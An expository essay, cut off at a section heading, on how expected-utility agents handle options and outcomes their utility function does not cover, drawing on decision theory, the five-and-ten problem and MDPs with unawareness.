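# Utility-maximising agents and options their utility function does not cover

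## What a utility function covers, and where it can be silent

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a person. Its options are the things it could choose to do, and each may lead to one of several outcomes. The agent's utility function assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to the theory, a rational agent chooses an option with the highest expected utility.

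The idea grew out of gambling. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces it to Blaise Pascal's correspondence with Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of a game that ends early. Pascal valued a gamble at its average payout in money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with the satisfaction it brings, which grows more slowly as a person gets richer. The modern versions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 and Leonard Savage in 1954. They no longer require outcomes to be sums of money or everyone to have the same utility function.

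A utility function, like any function, assigns values only to the things in its domain. An expected-utility agent may face an option, or a possible result of an option, that its utility function does not cover. What the agent does then, and whether it can even notice that something is missing, depends on where in the calculation the omission occurs and on what we mean when we say that an agent "has" a utility function.

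### The conservationist's choice

*Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson's book about decision-makers who have not thought of everything, describes a conservationist who cares only about getting rid of weeds and pests. She is dealing with the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and sees two options: release a moth that she hopes will eat the cactus, or go on uprooting the plants by hand. She does not know whether the moth would eat them. Decision theorists call these two possibilities states, meaning ways the world might be that the agent does not control and that help determine an option's outcome. Two options and two states make a table with four cells.

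| | Moth would eat the cactus | Moth would not eat the cactus |
|---|---|---|
| Release the moth | Cactus eradicated (10) | Cactus thriving, resources wasted (−2) |
| Keep uprooting by hand | Cactus thriving (0) | Cactus thriving (0) |

The utilities in brackets are inventions for the sake of the arithmetic. Suppose the conservationist thinks it as likely as not that the moth would eat the cactus. Then releasing it scores ½ × 10 + ½ × (−2) = 4. Uprooting by hand scores 0 whatever the moth is like, so she releases the moth. In general, for an option A,

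EU(A) = the sum, over all states s, of P(s) × u(outcome of A in s),

where P is the agent's probability for a state and u is her utility for an outcome. With these utilities her choice is not a close one. Releasing the moth wins whenever its probability p of eating the cactus makes 10p − 2(1 − p) greater than zero, which means any p above one sixth. The calculation does assume that releasing the moth has no effect on how likely it is to be a cactus-eating sort of moth, and Steele and Stefánsson make that assumption explicit.

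The example comes from Australian history. The moth did eradicate the cactus in the 1920s, but other introduced pest controls in Australia ended badly. With hindsight, it is easy to see that the table leaves out the risk that the moth might itself become a pest and eat native plants. It also leaves out alternatives that might have been available, such as a targeted chemical control or a different insect. An agent can't detect either omission from the scores, because they come out at 4 and 0 whether or not the table is complete.

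### Where the numbers come from

A person cannot look inward and read off a 10. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that she does not have to, because her preferences over gambles are enough to fix the numbers. Their gambles are lotteries, each of which yields various outcomes with stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists the four axioms that the preferences must satisfy:

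- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ordering, then some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, this stays true when we mix each of them, in the same proportion, with any third thing C.

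The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The continuity axiom makes it possible to measure these utilities. The textbook Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents, in *Preferences and Utility*, describes a method that gives the worst outcome utility 0 and the best utility 1. The utility of any other outcome is the probability *p* at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise. The conservationist is indifferent between a thriving cactus and a lottery with a one-in-six chance of eradication and wasted resources otherwise, so a thriving cactus has utility one sixth. Multiplying each utility by 12 and subtracting 2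 gives the table's values of 10, 0 and −2.

We can always multiply all the utilities by a positive number and add any constant, and the new function will represent the same preferences equally well. Only the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities are meaningful. Buchak notes that the position of zero is therefore not a real fact about the agent. This matters a good deal when the utility function is missing an entry.

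The theorem also assumes a fixed, finite set of outcomes and an agent that can compare every lottery over them. Every outcome in the set then gets a utility, but the theorem doesn't assign one to anything outside it. So if an agent's utility function doesn't cover some outcome, either that outcome is outside the set or the agent lacks some of the preferences that the axioms require.

The probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries are given, as they are for a roulette wheel, but in most real choices they are not. Savage therefore let the agent supply the probabilities too. In his theory, an act is a function from states to outcomes. In his example, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette. The act of breaking it maps the state "the egg is good" to a six-egg omelette and the state "the egg is rotten" to a ruined omelette. If the agent's preferences over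 acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine both a probability function over the states and a utility function over the outcomes.

The theory requires the agent to have preferences over every possible function from states to outcomes, including some that nobody could perform. The conservationist's table has two states and three distinct outcomes, which makes nine acts. She can perform only two of them. One of the other seven eradicates the cactus only if the moth would *not* eat it. All nine acts are built from the same two states and three outcomes. A plague of moths is not one of those outcomes, so the theory does not include an act that ends in one anywhere in her ranking.

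Thoma reports in *Decision Theory* that Savage wanted states to include everything relevant to the agent, and outcomes to include everything that might happen to her. He knew this was a lot to ask, and called a decision problem on this scale a "grand world" problem. Real agents work with "small worlds", coarser versions that leave most distinctions out. According to Thoma, the philosopher James Joyce holds that using a small world is rational to the extent that the agent is justified in believing that the grand world would give her the same answer. This standard is sensible, but the conservationist can't tell from her table whether she meets it. Steele and Stefánsson note that von Neumann and Morgenstern left only the agent's desires up to her, that Savage added her beliefs, and that both theories took the possible outcomes as given.

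### Two things "having a utility function" can mean

The theorems do not settle what a utility function is. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent the agent's preferences. Philosophers typically hold the mentalistic view and economists the behaviouristic one. Okasha thinks the mentalistic view is better for describing people, but that the behaviouristic view is indispensable for saying how they should choose. His contrast combines two questions that Buchak separates: whether preferences define utility or only reveal it, and whether utility corresponds to anything real in the agent, such as strength of desire. A functionalist, for example, can hold both that utility is real and that preferences partly constitute it.

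A cruder distinction is mostly enough for discussing gaps in a utility function. The function may summarise preferences the agent already has, or it may be a working component of the agent that produces its evaluations.

Suppose the utility function is only a summary of the conservationist's preferences. She compares outcomes in whatever way people do, and an observer records her comparisons as 10, 0 and −2. The numbers play no part in her thinking, so they can't keep her from considering an option or from noticing that the moths have started on the native plants. If she notices and forms a preference, the observer can add it to the summary, which is otherwise accurate in leaving that entry blank.

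A strict behaviourist would deny that an agent's preferences can have gaps. If preference is nothing more than choice, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, then preferences are complete on the assumption that the agent must choose something. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defends the completeness axiom in much the same way, on the grounds that an agent must act, and in acting it explicitly or implicitly prefers one outcome to another. On this view, the conservationist ranks a strange new option by whatever she does when she meets it, so the theory cannot advise her beforehand. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, relays the complaint that decision theory on this reading cannot restrict choice in novel situations.

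The component reading is easiest to see in a designed agent. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes one that works in two stages. It first uses its past actions and observations to infer a model of its environment, which is the program that best explains them. It then computes utility from the model instead of the raw observations. Hibbard wanted to prevent agents from doctoring their own observations to get a high score. He illustrates the idea with his dogs, which are out of sight. His mental picture of the house has them resting in the kitchen, so he judges that they are reasonably happy.

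The two-stage design has a difficulty that the summary reading does not, because the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The designer can only describe the things that matter and rely on the agent to find a match in its model. The description of a person, for instance, might consist of a name, an address and some photographs. Hibbard accepts that such a description may match nothing the agent has learned, in which case the agent will fail or keep searching. He argues from two simple examples, without a general proof, so the paper is evidence of how a scoring component could work, not of how agents in general evaluate things.

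In an agent of this kind, knowing about something and scoring it are separate operations, and one can succeed where the other fails. The world model may contain a detailed and accurate picture of a moth plague, including its probability, while the scoring component has no entry for moth plagues. The scoring component can still affect perception indirectly, because an agent that maximises utility will tend to look where it expects that looking will increase utility. This influences what the agent investigates but doesn't limit what it is able to see.

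The rule "maximise expected utility" has a similar ambiguity. Buchak points out that it can mean either "maximise the expectation of your given utility function" or "have preferences such that there is some utility function whose expectation you maximise". The first, narrower instruction gives an agent no guidance about an outcome its function does not cover. The second lets the agent form a new preference about such an outcome, provided it fits with the agent's existing preferences.

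### Priced, unpriced and unrepresented

The moth might eat the cactus and then the native plants. If the conservationist has thought of this outcome and given it a utility, say −20, it is *priced*. If she has thought of it, and perhaps even has a probability for it, but has no utility for it, it is *represented but unpriced*. If it never enters her table, as in the original example, it is *not represented*. When an agent's model leaves out a possibility, economists call this unawareness. It differs from giving the possibility a probability of zero, because a person who gives the moth plague probability zero has considered it and ruled it out.

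Having no assigned utility is also different from being unimportant. Steele and Stefánsson have the conservationist consider drought, which matters to her only as evidence about the moth. In one version, she gives the moth a 0.6 chance of eating the cactus if there is a drought and 0.9 if there is none, and she thinks a drought is as likely as not. Her overall probability is then 0.75, and with the utilities above, releasing the moth scores 7. She now has beliefs about the weather, which her utility function still leaves out, but this is not a gap. She values an eradicated cactus at 10 in a dry year or a wet one, so she has evaluated both outcomes and is indifferent between them.

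A utility function can cover an outcome that nobody has ever thought about. For example, a function that measures only how much prickly pear is left returns 10 for a landscape with no cactus and a great many moths. That score is wrong for the conservationist, who cares about pests of every kind. Designed agents are especially prone to this problem. In the general framework that Hibbard starts from, the utility function assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible history of actions and observations. An agent built that way will always have a score, but nothing in its calculations will indicate that the score ignores something its designer would have cared about.

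### A blank is not a zero

To see what a real blank does, suppose the conservationist now takes the moth plague seriously but cannot say how good or bad it would be. She splits the state in which the moth eats the cactus into two equal parts. There is a one-quarter chance that the moth eats the cactus and does no harm, a one-quarter chance that it eats the cactus and becomes a pest, and still a one-half chance that it ignores the cactus. Write x for the missing utility. Releasing the moth now scores

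¼ × 10 + ¼ × x + ½ × (−2) = 1.5 + x/4.

The total cannot be calculated without x. Leaving the term out has the same effect as setting x to zero, so releasing the moth scores 1.5 and still beats 0. But zero on this scale is the utility of a thriving cactus, so leaving the term out amounts to judging that trading the cactus for a plague of moths would leave the conservationist exactly as well off, which she has not judged.

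Filling the blank with zero causes a further problem when we rescale the utilities. If we add 10 to every utility in the original table, eradication becomes 20, a thriving cactus 10, and a thriving cactus with wasted resources 8. These numbers represent the same preferences as before. But if we fill the blank with zero again, releasing the moth scores ¼ × 20 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × 8 = 9, and uprooting by hand scores 10. The recommendation has flipped, although nothing about the conservationist or the moth has changed. Treating "no value" as "value zero" therefore makes her choice depend on an arbitrary zero point.

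She could instead ignore the pest state and rescale the other probabilities to add up to one. This gives the same recommendation on every scale, and on the original scale releasing the moth scores 2. But setting x to 2, the average of the two remaining outcomes, gives the same score, so this method also makes a hidden guess about the value of the moth plague.

If she refuses to guess, she cannot maximise utility, because choosing the best option means choosing one whose score is at least as high as every other option's. Releasing the moth has no score, so uprooting is neither at least as good as releasing it nor worse. Even if a third option scored 5 and beat uprooting, we could not call it the best of the three. The utility function doesn't determine what a machine would do here, so that depends on the rest of its programming. It might stop with an error, pass over the option, which amounts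 to ranking it last, or use a default score.

Some gaps in a utility function do not prevent a choice, however. The conservationist does not need to know x exactly. Releasing the moth is better than uprooting if x is above −6 and worse if x is below it, so she can choose without settling on a number if she is sure that a moth plague would be a minor nuisance, or sure that it would be a disaster. And if every option would lead to the same outcome in some state, an agent who accepts independence has good reason to ignore that state and compare the options in the remaining states, even if that outcome has no assigned utility.

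A missing utility is only one of the things that can go wrong. An expected-utility calculation has five steps, and a gap can open at each of them:

1. When the agent lists its options, it may leave out something it could do, as the conservationist leaves out the chemical control.
2. When it lists the outcomes of an option, it may overlook one, such as the moth becoming a pest.
3. When it assigns utilities, it may have no number for an outcome that it foresees.
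4. When it averages, the sum may fail to settle on any value, even though every outcome has a utility, if there are infinitely many outcomes to add up.
5. When it ranks the options, it may find two that it understands well and yet neither prefer one of them nor be indifferent.

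## Actions missing from the agent's list of options

The conservationist chose between releasing the moth and uprooting the cactus by hand, and she never thought to look for a targeted chemical. Whether she made a mistake depends on what counts as an option. If her options are all the things she could in fact do, her list was too short and she may have missed the best one. If they are only the things she believed she could do, her list was complete and she chose correctly.

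Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, imagines an agent who believes that her options are A and B, when they are really A and C. Both B and C have a higher expected utility than A. Decision theory should arguably not recommend C, because she doesn't know that she can do it, or B, because she can't do it. But that leaves only A, which looks worse to her than B.

### What belongs on the list

Schwarz begins with the acts an agent can perform. Roughly, he says an agent can do something if different beliefs and desires would have led her to a decision that brought it about. If the chemical was within reach, the conservationist could have used it, because she would have decided to use it if she had known about it.

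An option is a description of an act, and Schwarz proposes three conditions that link the descriptions on the list to the acts themselves:

- Ability: the agent can do everything on the list.
- Cover: for anything the agent can do, the list has an option that would bring it about if she chose it.
- Maximality: no option is a vaguer version of another. An agent who lists raising her left hand and raising her right hand does not also list raising a hand.

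The descriptions must also leave open whatever the agent is unsure of. Schwarz imagines a walker who comes across a bush and can't tell whether its berries are blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries. They are in fact blueberries, so if she eats one, eating a berry and eating a blueberry are the same act. Only "eating a berry" belongs on her list, because calculating the expected utility of eating a blueberry means supposing that the berry is a blueberry, which leaves out the risk of poisoning. To exclude such descriptions in general, Schwarz considers requiring that an agent could become certain of an option's description merely by making a decision. The walker could not become certain that she will eat a blueberry just by deciding to.

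This requirement conflicts with Cover. Schwarz uses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman aiming at a distant target. The marksman adjusts his posture to the wind and the quality of his rifle, which he can hold in thousands of slightly different ways. Cover requires a separate option for each, so the descriptions must be very precise. But he doesn't know the angles of his own joints, and deciding how to aim does not make him certain of them. Descriptions vague enough for him to be certain of would not distinguish his acts. Strictly speaking, he can't even be certain that his arms will move, since his muscles might have stopped working a moment ago.

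In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) treats an agent's options as the decisions she can make, rather than the acts that follow from them. In his example, Jane is hiking and comes to a raging creek, which she is able to ford but seriously doubts that she can. Suppose, for illustration, that getting across is worth 10 to her, turning back 0 and falling in −20, and that she gives herself a 0.6 chance of getting across. If fording the creek is an option, its expected utility is 10, because the calculation assumes that she fords it and so gets across. If the option is *deciding* to ford the creek, its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so she should turn back. Hedden takes the case to refute the view that options are whatever an agent is able to do, which he ascribes to Jeffrey and David Lewis. In the blog post *What are our options? (again)*, Schwarz agrees that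 the view is wrong but denies that Jeffrey and Lewis held it.

Hedden wants the list to meet three requirements. The agent must be able to do everything on it, she must believe she is able to, and any other agent with the same beliefs and desires must have the same list. He argues that only decisions meet all three, because on any attractive theory an agent's beliefs and desires determine which decisions she can make. One theory he discusses, from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is that an agent can decide to do anything unless she believes the decision would be ineffective.

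The second requirement implies that an act the agent has never thought of is not one of her options, so the conservationist who overlooks the chemical may still have done what she ought to do. But Bratman's theory, taken literally, implies that she can decide to use the chemical, because she has no beliefs about it and so doesn't believe that a decision to use it would be ineffective. Hedden also mentions a stricter version that excludes the chemical, since on that version she can decide to use it only if she believes the decision would work.

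Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, replies that Hedden's requirements that agents be able to take their options, and that agents with the same beliefs have the same options, together leave nobody with any options. Any agent could have a duplicate with the same mental states who is about to be killed by a bus. The duplicate has no time to decide anything, so she can't do anything and has no options. If agents in the same mental state must have the same options, the original agent has none either. Koon keeps the ability requirement, rejects the other, and concludes that no theory can guarantee that agents know what their options are.

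An agent's best option may then be one she has no idea exists. Koon accepts that we can't expect her to take it, and that blaming her for missing it seems unfair unless her ignorance results from her own negligence. If forced to choose, Koon would ask what the agent *ought* to believe she can do, given her evidence, rather than what she does believe. Koon also reports that Hedden has since dropped his belief requirement. On the evidence-based standard, the conservationist is open to criticism for overlooking the chemical if she had a leaflet about it on her desk, but not if she had no evidence that it existed.

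Schwarz thinks treating options as decisions is on the right track but doesn't solve the problem of the marksman. If we say the marksman decides to shoot at the target, we fail to distinguish between thousands of choices. If we say he decides to hold his joints at certain angles, he doesn't know which angles he is choosing. Schwarz's solution comes from robotics. A robot's decision module sends commands to its motors. The robot can have an arbitrary label for each command and learn from experience how likely it is to move left after choosing a given label. Schwarz proposes modelling people in the same way. Every decision an agent can make has a label in her probability function, and she chooses between these labels, which he calls "virtual" options. Because a label describes nothing, she can be certain which one she has chosen without being certain of anything about the world. There can also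 be as many labels as there are decisions.

The labels satisfy Cover by stipulation, so on this model nothing an agent can do is missing from her list. The conservationist lacks a belief that connects any of her options with the chemical. She can pick up the telephone and order it, but she doesn't associate any sequence of movements with that result. Koon gets a similarly complete list by counting every combination of the smallest movements an agent can consciously control as an option, but admits that nobody could write it out. Any real agent must work from a shorter list. Schwarz considers this usually harmless, because the details we leave out would rarely change the verdict. Leaving out a safe and effective chemical, however, would change it.

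### Acts the agent is certain not to take

An act can be on the list and still get no score. This can happen in Jeffrey's version of expected utility, which treats acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions that have probabilities. His formula is

EU(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(O given A) × u(O),

where P(O given A) is ordinarily defined as P(O and A) divided by P(A). In the conservationist's original table, the weights were the probabilities of the states, and the probability that she would release the moth played no part. In Jeffrey's formula it is the number we divide by.

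Suppose she thinks there is a 0.1 chance that she will release the moth, and a 0.05 chance that she will release it and it will eradicate the cactus. The probability of eradication given release is then 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, and releasing the moth scores 4, as before. If she comes to think she is less likely to release it, both probabilities can shrink in proportion, and the score stays the same. But if she becomes certain that she will uproot the cactus by hand, both probabilities are zero, and 0/0 is undefined. She then can't score releasing the moth, because she has no probabilities with which to average the utilities she assigns to the outcomes that could follow.

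She could choose the missing number herself, but nothing in her beliefs would restrict her choice. If she rated releasing the moth at −1,000, she would keep uprooting by hand and never observe anything that could correct the rating.

A program that can reason about its own source code may be able to prove what it will do, and researchers on idealised agents have studied the problems this can cause. Their standard example is the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a version in which the agent is a simple program that knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out whatever amount the program takes. The program searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to one payoff and that taking the $10 leads to a lower one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the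 $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. We would expect the search to fail, since the $10 is worth more.

But if the program searches for long enough, it succeeds. Let Q be the statement "if the program takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose that there is a proof of Q. The program finds it and takes the 5.
2. The first half of Q is then true, because the world pays out 5. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, whatever comes after it.
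3. So if Q is provable, Q is true. The logic in which the program searches for proofs is strong enough to establish this.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, says that if a system can prove "if Q is provable, then Q is true", it can prove Q.

The program therefore finds a proof of Q and takes the 5. Every step of the argument is valid, so for agents that search for proofs, a commenter on the forum post *two issues with playing chicken with the universe* seems wrong to suggest that an agent that takes the 5 while imagining taking the 10 has "a mental quirk rather than anything fundamental". The problem is using a logical "if" to ask what *would* happen. A program with fixed code that takes the 5 could not have taken the 10, so asking what it would have got by taking the 10 is asking about a logical impossibility. Soares and Fallenstein call such questions counterpossibles, and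 discuss attempts to base a decision theory on them using graphical models and proof search. Once a program can prove that it will take the 5, it can prove any statement about what follows if it takes the 10, whereas Jeffrey's formula gives no answer.

Some repairs ensure that the agent never rules out any of its acts. The forum post *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a related failure in an agent that gets its expectations from a simulated betting market. A trader can make an action look bad. The agent then avoids the action, so the trader loses no money and can repeat this in the next round. One attempted fix is for the agent to take every possible action with some small probability, which gives it data on all of them. The analogous fix for programs that search for proofs is the "chicken rule", under which a program that proves it will not take an action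 immediately takes it. With this rule, a program that proves only true statements can never prove that it will avoid an action.

Random exploration can greatly reduce an agent's utility. If one action has a utility of −10,000, an agent that takes it once in every hundred choices loses an average of 100 units of utility per choice. The results of taking an action at random may also differ from the results of taking it deliberately. Schwarz describes a person who will get a reward if she closes her eyes unintentionally and a punishment if she closes them on purpose. She sensibly decides to keep them open, so if they do close, it will most likely be by accident. The probability of a reward *given that she closes them* is therefore high. By Jeffrey's formula, closing her eyes looks like a good option, but only because she is not going to choose it.

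The forum post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* proposes that the agent should reason about a different agent, constructed to take the action in question. Facts about the constructed agent would not be facts about the reasoning agent, so the loop in the five-and-ten argument could not start. The post's author had not tested the idea in a theorem prover and was not sure whether the problem was still open.

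An agent can also evaluate an act without dividing by the act's probability. Causal decision theory uses the probability of an outcome on the supposition that the agent *were* to perform the act, which need not be a ratio of two of her current probabilities. Designers of artificial agents often use a transition model, which specifies how likely each result is for each action in each situation, but not how likely the agent is to take the action. An agent with such a model can therefore score an action it is certain not to take, as long as the model has an entry for that action. Schwarz suggests that his virtual options may help to justify the common intuition that decision-makers should treat their choices as interventions, unconstrained by their beliefs about the natural world.

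### Searching for an unlisted action

Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, study agents whose models leave out some of the actions they could take. They start from the Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of repeated choice. An agent in an MDP is always in one of a finite number of situations, called states. Each action has some probability of leading to each state and earns the agent a numerical reward. A traditional MDP assumes that the agent knows all the actions, but in the version with unawareness it may know only some of them. The agent also has a special action called *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged and may reveal a new action that it can use from then on.

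A chess player explores by thinking, while someone with a new video game explores by trying unfamiliar combinations of buttons. Both face a large space of potential actions, of which only a few are useful. Halpern and colleagues point out that a mathematician looking for a proof is in principle searching the space of English texts, though she is unlikely to think of it that way. The useful action is already somewhere in the space, much as every decision already has a label in Schwarz's model.

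D(*j*, *t*) measures how easy the search is. It is the probability that the agent discovers a new action on attempt *t* if *j* actions remain undiscovered and all its earlier attempts have failed. Halpern and colleagues assume that having more actions left to find never makes it harder to find one. The effect of repeated failure depends on the kind of search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone rules out part of the surface each time, so her chances improve. Someone testing combinations at random has the same chance every time. Halpern and colleagues expect the chances of someone looking for a proof to fall as she becomes discouraged.

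Their main result concerns D(1, *t*), the probability of success when only one action is left to find. Add up D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) and so on for ever. If the total grows without limit, the agent can learn to play near-optimally, which means that it can get as close as we like to the average reward it could have earned by knowing every action from the start, with a probability as close to 1 as we like. If the total converges to a finite number, and no single attempt is certain to succeed, then in general no algorithm can guarantee to come within some fixed distance of that reward. The negative result assumes that a missing action could improve on the known ones. It holds even if the agent knows how many actions there are and what the highest possible reward is. (If there is only one situation, the relevant sum is that of D(*j*, *t*), where *j* is the number of actions actually missing.)

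The sum matters because of what it implies about repeated failure. The probability that the first *t* attempts all fail is

(1 − D(1, 1)) × (1 − D(1, 2)) × … × (1 − D(1, *t*)).

Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this product is at most e^(−sum), so the probability of continued failure shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum converges, that probability levels off above zero.

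Halpern and colleagues give an example with one situation and two actions. The agent knows the first action and its reward. It also knows that there is exactly one other action and that its reward is higher, so all it lacks is the action itself. Let D(1, *t*) be 1/(*t* + 1)², so that the chance of success is 1/4 on the first attempt, 1/9 on the second and 1/16 on the third. The probability of failing on attempt *t* is then

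1 − 1/(*t* + 1)² = *t*/(*t* + 1) × (*t* + 2)/(*t* + 1).

Multiplying these together gives (1/2 × 3/2) × (2/3 × 4/3) × (3/4 × 5/4) and so on. Everything cancels except the first fraction and the last, which leaves (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)). This is always greater than one half, so the agent is more likely than not to miss the better action, however long it searches. If the known action earns 4 per turn and the missing one 10, no method of searching has an expected reward above 7.

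If D(1, *t*) declines slightly more slowly, as 1/(*t* + 1), the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. The probability of failing every time up to *t* is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *t*/(*t* + 1), which cancels to 1/(*t* + 1) and approaches zero as *t* grows.

| Attempts so far | Probability the action is still undiscovered, if D = 1/(*t* + 1)² | The same, if D = 1/(*t* + 1) |
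|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.545 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |

A search that is bound to succeed eventually may still be too slow to be useful. If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, as it does when D is 1/(*t* + 1), the agent can learn in polynomial time, which computer scientists usually regard as manageable. If the sum grows only as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm, learning takes exponential time. For example, if the probability of failure falls as 1/ln *t*, reducing it to 5% takes about 485 million attempts. Halpern and colleagues conclude that if a robot's chances of discovery are this poor, its designers should have engineers supply the actions.

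The assumption that more undiscovered actions never make discovery harder is also important. Halpern and colleagues drop it in another example, in which D is 1/(*t* + *j*) and the rewards of the actions are 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent can be confident of finding all the actions if it knows an upper limit on their number. Otherwise, it can never draw any conclusion from its failures, because a long run of them is likely if very many actions remain. However long it has searched without success, there could be enough undiscovered actions that its failure had a probability of at least 0.9 and its best known reward is only a tenth of the highest available.

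When near-optimal play is possible, an algorithm called URMAX achieves it. URMAX extends an earlier algorithm, RMAX, which encourages the agent to try actions it has not yet tested enough by treating them as though they earned the highest possible reward. URMAX applies the same optimism to exploring, up to a limit. In each situation, the agent explores until the sum of D(1, *t*) reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of situations and δ is the allowed overall risk of failure. With one situation, a 5% risk and D equal to 1/(*t* + 1), the agent explores at most 121 times without success before stopping. With D equal to 1/(*t* + 1)², the sum never exceeds about 0.645, so the limit is never reached.

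An agent running URMAX doesn't need to know how many situations or actions there are, or how large the rewards can be. It starts with low guesses and keeps raising them, so URMAX never finishes, and the agent may never be able to tell that it has found everything worth finding.

The agent does need to know D, and a mistake about D can be serious. Suppose an agent believes it has a constant one-in-ten chance of finding a missing action each time it explores, but the real chance is 1/(*t* + 1)². With the same 5% risk, it will give up after 44 failures, believing it would almost certainly have found a missing action by then if there were one. In fact, it would still not have found an existing one 51% of the time.

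### A simulated robot learns to walk

Six years later, *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (Rong, Halpern and Saxena, 2016) applied the model to a simulated humanoid robot, 45 centimetres tall with 20 joints, that had to get from the centre of an arena to the edge, five metres away. Each action was a sequence of four poses lasting about half a second in total. Only six leg and ankle joints varied. Allowing each of these joints two positions gives 64 poses and about 17 million actions, and allowing three gives 729 poses and 282 billion actions. An action counted as useful if it moved the robot without making it fall over.

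Rong and colleagues ran URMAX for 24 hours in each of three conditions. In two, the robot explored by testing actions at random. In the third, a human expert suggested directions of movement that resemble human walking and pointed out that the mirror image of a useful action is likely to be useful too. The robot also began this third condition with a ready-made action for standing up, and each of its ankles could take ten positions.

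| How the robot explored | Possible actions | Useful actions found | Best average reward per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, two positions per joint | 17 million | 131 | 4.3 cm |
| At random, three positions per joint | 282 billion | 89 | 6.8 cm |
| With expert hints | 6.6 trillion | 180 | 8.4 cm |

The reward is the distance gained from the centre. The robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling, and the best was walking backwards. Two simpler methods did worse in the same amount of time. Random sequences of actions took the robot no further than 34 centimetres before it fell. Finding useful actions and repeating each one produced only one successful gait, at 0.6 centimetres per second. Rong and colleagues report a best speed of about 8 centimetres per second, against a record of 34 for this model of robot. Their table has almost the same figure in centimetres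 per *action*, and since an action takes half a second, one of the units must be wrong.

Each condition had only one trial, so chance could account for the differences between them. Rong and colleagues write that finer control led to more useful actions, but in the two random conditions the number fell from 131 to 89. They also report that bad hints from the expert made the robot do worse than random testing.

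In the experiment, a search of this kind found good actions in a day, but it did far less searching than would be needed to guarantee near-optimal play. When the robot picks at random from 282 billion actions, its chance of finding the last useful one is tiny but constant, so the sum of D(1, *t*) grows without limit. For a 5% risk of failure, however, URMAX's rule would require up to about 3.3 trillion attempts in each of the robot's 1,460 situations. At half a second per attempt, a single situation would take more than 50,000 years of simulated movement.

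The robot was also "unaware" of its useful actions only in a limited sense. Its designers had defined the whole space of possible actions in advance, and the robot had to find out which of them were useful. The conservationist could search this way if she had a catalogue of every pest control on the market, but not if no one had ever thought of chemical control.

### Whether to search, and what a discovery is worth

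An agent will explore only if it suspects that there is something to find. Halpern and colleagues set aside agents that are unaware of their own unawareness, because such agents should clearly ignore the missing actions. If the conservationist is sure that the moth and the spade are her only options, she expects an afternoon in the library to take up her time and turn up nothing. She therefore maximises expected utility by not going, even if the first book on the shelf mentions the chemical.

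If she does suspect that she has missed something, searching becomes another option that she has to score. Suppose that the afternoon at the library would lower her utility by 0.5 and give her a one-in-four chance of finding a new option. Releasing the moth still scores 4. Going to the library is then worthwhile if ¼ × (v − 4) is more than 0.5, where v is the expected utility of whatever she would find, so v must be above 6. She can't calculate v in the usual way, because she doesn't know what the option is or what it might lead to.

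The agent in Halpern and colleagues' example does not have this difficulty, because it knows the reward of the missing action in advance. URMAX avoids it by being optimistic and by judging success by the average reward over an unlimited number of turns. Reward lost during any finite search does not affect that average, so the agent can explore for a very long time before settling on a policy. The conservationist, however, releases the moth only once, and the cactus keeps spreading while she is in the library.

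Once an MDP agent has found a new action, it learns the action's reward by trying it. Halpern and colleagues let the agent observe the reward as a number, like the points in a video game, so it never has to judge how good a new result is. The conservationist gets no such number when she discovers a new option. If the chemical only kills the cactus, she already has a utility for that outcome, and she can score the chemical once she has some idea of how likely it is to work. But a new act can also add states and outcomes to her model. If the chemical kills the cactus and dyes the river red, she will see the red river when she tries it, but she will still have to decide how bad that is.

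## Outcomes the agent has never conceived

An agent can also overlook an outcome of an option that she has thought about carefully, as the conservationist overlooked the plague of moths.

Steele and Stefánsson count an agent as aware of a possibility if she could factor it into her decision without gathering evidence or reflecting further. She may be unaware of something because nobody has the concept yet, or because she has forgotten it for the moment. For example, when Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative. Scientists had already discovered that human activity could warm the climate, but the people who chose hydropower did not take this into account, so they were unaware of one of the best reasons for their choice.

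### How unawareness differs from low probability

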